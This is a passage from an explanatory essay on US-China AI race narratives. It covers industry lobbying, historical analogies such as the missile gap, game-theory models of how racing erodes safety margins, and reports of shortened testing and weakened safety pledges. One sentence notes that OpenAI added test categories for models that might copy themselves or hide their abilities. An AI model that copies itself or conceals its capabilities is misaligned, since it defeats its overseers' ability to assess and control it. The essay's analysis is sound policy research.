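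Critics of the industry often describe the warning as a way to avoid rules, but it also attracts money. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that because economic and security goals are merging, American AI companies gain the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), citing the lobbying study, adds that racing makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

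Tracing arguments and payments can show who warned of China and who profited, but not what Congress or the Pentagon would have done without the warnings. The armed forces had other reasons to buy AI, including the war in Ukraine. Researchers who look for companies invoking China will find many, but won't learn how often those companies relied on other arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, partly addresses this. It coded 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 instances of industry influence. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. But those events were in Europe and South Korea, where companies have less reason to talk about beating China than they do in Washington.

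The Transformer article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that also supports the center where the author works. People worried about such risks tend to want the regulation that warnings of falling behind are used to oppose. But the article names Open Philanthropy's grantees among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race, which would be surprising if it had been written to please the foundation.

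### Can the warning create the race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They worried that both could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. CNAS (2019), a defense think tank in Washington, promoted the stronger argument that the perception of a race was more dangerous to each country than falling behind, because it would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

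Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and on this view the only race to AGI is between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also reproduces this argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true.

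If Americans mistakenly believed that China was racing them, the belief could come true through a security dilemma. China would speed up in response to American racing, and the Americans would take that as proof that they had been right. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge collection of essays whose contributors think the arms race framing's power to make itself true matters more than its accuracy.

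Confirming the theory would take evidence that Chinese policy moved toward racing after American race talk, and that Chinese officials gave that talk as a reason. Private records might show this in a later decade. For now, outsiders could watch for signs of a state push for AGI that have not yet appeared, such as pooled chips, or for Beijing waiving its checks on new models. They would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that Chinese officials changed their minds because AI had improved.

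The evidence so far is thin. Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. The theory predicts this effect, but this is only one person's account. China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 does not mention AGI, while the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. This cautiously worded change is a small step in the predicted direction, but improvements in AI models could explain it as well as American speeches could.

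Some of the history goes against the theory. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before most of the American alarm and helped cause it. China has since clearly responded to American actions and products, from export controls to Anthropic's models, but nobody has yet shown that it responded to American warnings, except insofar as those warnings led to the controls. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

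The theory fits events inside the United States better. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems, arguing that speed wins. According to Arbel and Tokson, he said the military must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose goals do not fully match its users'. Here, belief in a race changed what a government was willing to risk, regardless of what China was doing.

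### The missile gap

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The best-known American case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made the predicted "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

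The gap did not exist. By September 1961, the agencies had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had about four missiles ready to fire, so the earlier figure of 500 was more than a hundred times too high. By then the United States had several dozen missiles of its own and missile submarines at sea.

Most of the people who gave the warning believed it. Analysts could not see what Soviet factories had built, so they estimated what the factories could build, and Soviet leaders claimed to have more missiles than they did. But the military services' interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but would not publish the secret evidence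 for his doubts.

Correcting the estimate did not stop the buildup. Kennedy's defense secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration kept expanding its forces. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and another 656 missiles on submarines. Soviet leaders sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for their weakness. By 1970 they had about 1,300 intercontinental missiles, more than the Americans, so a gap did open, about ten years late. The American buildup was probably one cause, along with the Soviet humiliation over Cuba. This is closer to a self-fulfilling warning than anything yet documented in AI.

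Warnings about Chinese AI models are better supported than warnings of a missile gap were, because outsiders can test the models themselves. The claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is more like the 1958 estimates of Soviet missiles. It is based on what China could do with its chips and engineers, because there is little sign that the state is doing so.

### The German bomb

American scientists had better reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt about this in a letter in August 1939. The Manhattan Project that eventually followed cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

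German officials concluded in 1942 that they could not build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. They kept a small reactor program, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

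The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the danger that had brought him there was gone, but almost none of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

Fear of Germany was never the government's only reason for building the bomb, however. The United States was also at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had discussed using the bomb there in September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg. Rotblat later recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The government would therefore have had reasons to continue some of the work even if it had reconsidered everything. Still, the end of the German threat led to strikingly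 little reconsideration. Few officials knew about the evidence, most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and the public knew nothing, so hardly anyone could ask whether the original reason still held.

### When the warning is right

Some warnings about Chinese AI have held up well. Within a few years of Zuckerberg's testimony, TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had become one of Facebook's most serious competitors. Wang's full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war" appeared in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind. Even Graylin, who rejects the race narrative, reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026.

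Zuckerberg and Wang both stood to gain from what they said, and both had a point. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it cannot settle whether the claim is true, especially when every side has an interest. Anthropic benefits if Washington believes chip sales to China are dangerous, while Nvidia benefits if it believes they are harmless, and at least one of them must be largely wrong.

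Many of the people who give these warnings are sincere. Biden's officials told Axios reporters, in conversations not meant for quotation, that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana calls the contest "a moral race", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Even people who don't share his view of the United States can see why someone might fear powerful AI in the hands of a one-party state that already uses it for surveillance. Amodei has the same fear, so although he called for a slower pace, he said the United States could slow down only to the extent that China would not catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

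Even a sincere and accurate warning needs a remedy that fits it. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told senators that export controls were important for preserving America's advantage over China. Whether or not they work, controls on chips at least address China's progress directly, unlike a campaign against safety tests in California. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the race between the superpowers, and the one among companies, as "barely controlled", and finds little sign of an arms control agreement. He does not treat the superpowers' race as a reason for fewer rules.

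## How a race can lower safety: the formal models

Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Researchers have modeled this kind of trade-off between speed and safety mathematically since 2013. A developer's safety margin is the time, testing and precaution it keeps between what its system can do and what tests have shown to be safe. In a race, each developer can get ahead by giving up some of that margin, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Formal models show how far safety margins can fall and what might stop the decline. However, they can't show that real developers behave like the players in them, and changing their assumptions can reverse their results.

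### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the first AI counts, so the losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

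A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − D, which gives the runner-up a chance of almost s − D of winning the full prize. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s being greater than D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the highest safety that gives the runner-up no reason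 to overtake. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and its nearly 10% chance of success would be better than the zero payoff from losing. With the same gap and e = 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The same team wins in both cases, so the rivalry affects only how dangerous the AI is.

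Governments and companies could try to reduce e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the others value the donations as highly as profits of their own, this in effect halves e. With a gap of 0.2, that raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Developers gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. But they have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money might be able to obstruct the courts.

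### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting precautions gains little. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both teams take full precautions if neither knows even its own capability, and there is no disaster. The average chance of disaster rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if each knows both capabilities.

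A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning without cutting precautions, so cutting them endangers a victory it may already have. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But sharing information can also lower the risk. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each of the two teams knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any capabilities, but nobody could arrange that now that developers publish their benchmark scores.

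Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, and e = 1 and μ = 2 as before, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader, and each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

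Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect of the number of competitors, but through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

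### Safe and unsafe play over many rounds

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, whereas developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) choose between safe and unsafe work in each of many rounds. They copy whichever strategy is earning the most. Safe work costs money and is slower. Developers earn some income from products each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large final prize. A developer that has worked unsafely throughout loses all its gains with probability p.

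When the final prize is near, it is worth so much more than income from products that the income can be ignored. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, p (the chance that an unsafe developer loses the prize) is 60%, and the prize is worth 1 per unit of time at the safe pace. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also share it and get it sooner, but they keep it only 40% of the time, so each gets 0.3. If only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, worth 0.6 after allowing for the risk, and the safe one gets roughly nothing.

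This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Working unsafely earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a safe rival, and 0.3 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. If p rises to 70%, with the prize and speeds unchanged, a lone unsafe developer gets only 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by staying safe. The greater danger turns the game into a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other and races if it does not.

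Regulation helps only in a middle range of risk. If unsafe work is k times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better by being safe once the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/k, but safe behavior spreads by imitation only once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3k). (The 3 arises because an unsafe developer that meets one safe and one unsafe rival collects a prize and a half, three times what a safe developer collects from the same two.) For k = 1.5, the limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, imitation leads developers to work unsafely, which leaves them all worse off, and regulators can help by requiring safety. Above 78%, developers work safely without regulation. Below 33%, a safety rule makes them worse off because the speed they lose outweighs the risk they avoid. Extra competitors raise the upper limit, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

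If the final prize is a long way off, the advice can be reversed. Developers then depend on income from their products, which they lose in any round when they are caught working unsafely. If the risk of a setback is also low, they can be more cautious than is good for them, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking.

However, "good" here means high average earnings for the developers. When a setback occurs, the racers lose their gains, but no one else is affected. If an accident could also hurt the public, rules would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk than these figures imply, and encouraging risk would make sense in fewer cases.

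The model also assumes that every developer competes with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe work became much less common in these networks, and a regulator could influence the whole field through a few well-connected companies. This is promising for frontier AI, where a handful of companies do most of the development.

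### When a moratorium can serve self-interest

A moratorium is an agreed or legislated halt to a defined kind of AI development. The usual objection is that each state would gain by breaking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this objection by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, a state that pauses alone always loses, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so the result would be the same however large the danger.

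Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the catastrophe and allow it to be much worse than losing. Two states each choose to pause or to race toward superintelligence. Pausing means taking full precautions. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% chance, if it wins, that it loses control of what it has built. Four quantities then decide what each state should do:

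- Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, which both states pay, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ is the amount of chance in the race. When it is close to zero, the smallest lead guarantees victory.

Depending on these values, the states face one of four strategic situations. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, they can settle on both pausing or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, it is rational for both to pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

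For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and about 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Doubling σ lowers those boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Subversion requires a gap between the states. With a lead of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, it occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

Chance matters this much because a state that pauses alone might still win by luck, and if it does, nobody runs the 15% risk. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win. They describe σ instead as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

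Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which is sound, but the 15% is a judgment. It draws on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

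In a simpler example, two equal states each choose whether to race, and a state that races alone always wins. If at least one races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The table gives a state's average result for each combination of its own choice and its rival's.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
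|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| The state races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the best reply only when 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, so C must be at least 7/3, or about 2.3. If the loser of a safe race keeps 0.3 instead of nothing, a joint pause is worth 0.65 to each state and C need only be 4/3. If the loser keeps 0.7, neither state would break a joint pause even at C = 0. Anything that makes losing less bad therefore makes a moratorium easier to keep. A rival's ability to copy the leader's models within months might do so.

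If the rival races, the state faces the danger whether or not it races too, so −0.15C appears in both cells of that column and racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 7/3. Above that, it is a trust game, in which a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, but only while each believes that the other is keeping to it.

A greater danger reduces the trust the states need. At C = 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will pause too. At C = 5 the figure is 52%, and at C = 10 it is 27%. So two governments that distrust each other could still keep a moratorium if both thought the catastrophe would be bad enough.

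In both versions, a pause still ends in a safe superintelligence, which one of the two states wins. This is an optimistic assumption. If a moratorium meant that nobody got superintelligence, and each state valued that at 0, C would have to be at least 17/3 (about 5.7) for a joint pause to hold. A state that feared domination would presumably prefer no superintelligence to a safe one won by its rival, which would lower the required C.

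### Why a shared danger might not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even an enormous shared danger need not slow a race. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and is best known for its "suicide region", the range of conditions under which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A single investor facing a risk of ruin normally has a reason to wait. Tan argues that having a rival removes this reason, because waiting does not protect a player from the rival's mistakes.

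Suppose that AGI is worth V to the first of two players to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying costs I and is safe with probability π, and a failure causes each player a loss of C. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)C − I, and the other has −(1 − π)C. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from failure, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I/π, but it is better than neither player deploying only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)C)/π.

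If I is 1, π is 80% and C is 20, players start to race when V reaches 1.25, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 6.25. If C rises to 100, they still race from 1.25, but the expected payoff stays negative until V reaches 26.25. A greater danger therefore makes the suicide region larger without deterring anyone from racing. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to start one.

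Developers have even more reason to race when each believes it is safer than the others. Suppose a developer thinks its AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. If the harm from an unsafe AGI is C = 20, letting the rival go first adds 2 to the developer's expected harm, and at C = 100 it adds 10. If every developer believes it is the safest, which can't be true of them all, those most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan calls this the savior's trap.

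Tan proposes either making the first player to deploy pay for the danger or sharing the prize. The liability would have to be 2C, which no company or state could pay if C were the cost of global ruin. With the numbers above and C at 20, sharing the prize would require guaranteeing 44% of it to the player that comes second.

Tan's result and Roussel's are compatible. The payoff for following assumes that the rival deploys, so Tan is comparing the two cells in the right-hand column of the table, where C also cancels. Roussel and colleagues also include the case in which neither state races. If each player believed that the other would hold back, each would compare deploying with carrying on as before, and C would not cancel. Tan accepts that cooperation was stable in an earlier RAND Corporation model when the danger exceeded the advantage of going first, but replies that the players in that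 model had not yet begun to race. The disagreement is therefore about whether a race that has started can still stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that can stop. Two firms can change speed at any time, and each can see how far the other has progressed. Safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits stays the same or rises as that firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety research.

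When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, as in a trust game. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by continuing to race. When the danger is high, the leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never stops. A large danger deters racing in this model because the leader controls the danger. A follower adds none until it catches up, so the leader's pause makes both safer, whereas waiting has no such effect in Tan's model.

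Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms learn about each other's models only when they are deployed, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds, and at intermediate levels of danger a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but their teams choose once and can use information only to decide how many precautions to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use information to notice that a rival has broken a deal, and the threat of being noticed keeps the deal going. Openness about what laboratories have built internally therefore seems more useful when there is an agreement to enforce.

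### What changes when the assumptions do

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Rendall and colleagues state outright that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. The assumption is plausible for long tests before release and for work on problems that customers never notice, but it is less true of precautions that improve the product. For example, training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to invent, made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Accidents can also slow a developer down, and Han and colleagues note that their model leaves out the delays that unsafe work may cause.

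The leader can be much safer if even some precautions do not slow development. In the 2013 model, if the first 0.3 of safety had no effect on speed, a leader with a gap of 0.2 and e = 1 could choose a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.2 without falling behind. The race would still push teams to drop precautions that do slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also make firms too slow, since each may wait to learn from the other's experiments.

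Slower development is not automatically safer either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a powerful one in use. Delay gives researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, it could only add to the danger from models in use.

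In Gan's main scenario, safety research works quickly, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute goes to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the danger.

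Models of two states also treat each state as a single player. Roussel and colleagues admit that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a long-term benefit. Companies make most of the decisions in both countries, so a government that wanted to pause would first have to stop its own companies from racing each other.

Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because the others slow down only partly. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75%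 to 54%. A government can impose a limit on all its companies at once, which none of them can do alone.

The players are also assumed to know the risk and agree on it. In the simple game with two states, a joint pause holds at a 15% risk only if C is at least 7/3. That threshold rises to 9 at a 5% risk and falls to 2/3 at a 30% risk. Suppose both governments put C at 5, but one believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 30%. The first will race even if the other pauses. The second, if it understands this, will race too, because racing is still the best reply to racing. The more worried government would then be in a race that it believes has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe.

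People may also respond to risk less than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up more than 300 participants in a game based on Han's. Safe play moved a participant forward one step, while unsafe play moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

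Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%. They found no significant difference, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafely. Being behind also seemed to matter, as the paper's title says, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a catastrophe they would share with their rival.

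## Evidence that competition has shortened safety margins

Since 2024, AI developers have cut the time they spend testing some models and weakened some of their safety promises. In several cases the people involved named competition as a reason, which fits what the formal models predict for a leader with a rival close behind. But a company may also test faster because its methods have improved, and a new government may drop a safety rule mainly because its political opponents wrote it. There is better evidence that competition among American companies caused these changes than that competition with China did.

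### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

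The pressure these people described was commercial. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports them saying that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it is a short second-hand account, and City AM names only the American rivals. The dates also suggest that competition from China did not start the practice. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date that May. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry at the time.

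OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, and GPT-4's testing took longer partly because testers in 2022 were still working out by hand what to look for in a model of that kind. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know about. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them unless someone had already thought to check.

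The reports are fairly good evidence that testing got shorter. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because the eight anonymous people may not know why executives chose a release date. They are weaker still as evidence that shorter testing led to harm, because they don't identify a harmful model that longer testing would have stopped.

### Safety reports that came late

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model that describes the tests they ran and what they found. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in late August.

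When a report is late, people are using the model before outsiders can check the developer's reasoning, although the developer may still have run the tests. Critics blamed the race for these delays, but they inferred that motive from the timing, and the companies gave other explanations. The cases are good evidence that disclosure has weakened, but they don't establish why.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

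OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

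Suppose OpenAI requires five safeguards for a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar model with two. OpenAI could then drop to three and still be more protective than its rival. If every careful developer had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the whole industry's standards to slightly above its own. The condition about overall risk limits this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since 2024.

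The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from rivals and left itself room to yield, but not that it has yielded. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that in the same revision OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, in which its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, but added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide what they can do. OpenAI also promised to publish reports on its safeguards. In August 2026 it began rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this followed a breach of another company's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model and a finding that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

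In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The promise had been in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and, apart from the exception added in 2024, did not depend on what other developers did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued in the new policy, the third version, that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

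This change has the clearest link to competition of any that companies have made, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. It reasoned like a player in a trust game who does not expect the others to show restraint. That reasoning may be correct, since a pause by one company would do little good if the others took its place. But a promise to stop that lapses when rivals keep going is least likely to hold in a close race, when the public would especially want it to.

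*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group. Calvin objected to the lost pledge and to a second, weaker safety framework that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei answered that Anthropic needed both changes for flexibility. He also listed decisions from the same year that had cost Anthropic money, including support for California's AI safety law and strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of the company, accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Even after giving up the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026.

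Amodei thinks competition erodes safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom", and in November he called that pressure "very real". He is well placed to know, but he was also arguing for rules that would bind his competitors, so his testimony deserves some weight but cannot settle the matter. He says Anthropic should not stop altogether because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic therefore cites foreign rivals when arguing that a general halt would be wrong, but commercial rivals when explaining why promising to pause alone is impractical.

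### Governments that dropped safety rules

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and ordered officials to undo policies that stood in the way. Rendall and colleagues quote his administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

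Competition was one of several motives for revoking Biden's order on AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it imposed left-wing ideas on AI as well as hindering innovation, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day. A Republican president might well have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

Trump referred to foreign rivals more directly when he argued for overriding state laws. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation, he signed an order in December 2025 that described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order created a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. He again gave other reasons, including the cost to companies of following 50 different sets of rules and a belief that Colorado's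 law against algorithmic discrimination would make models give untrue answers.

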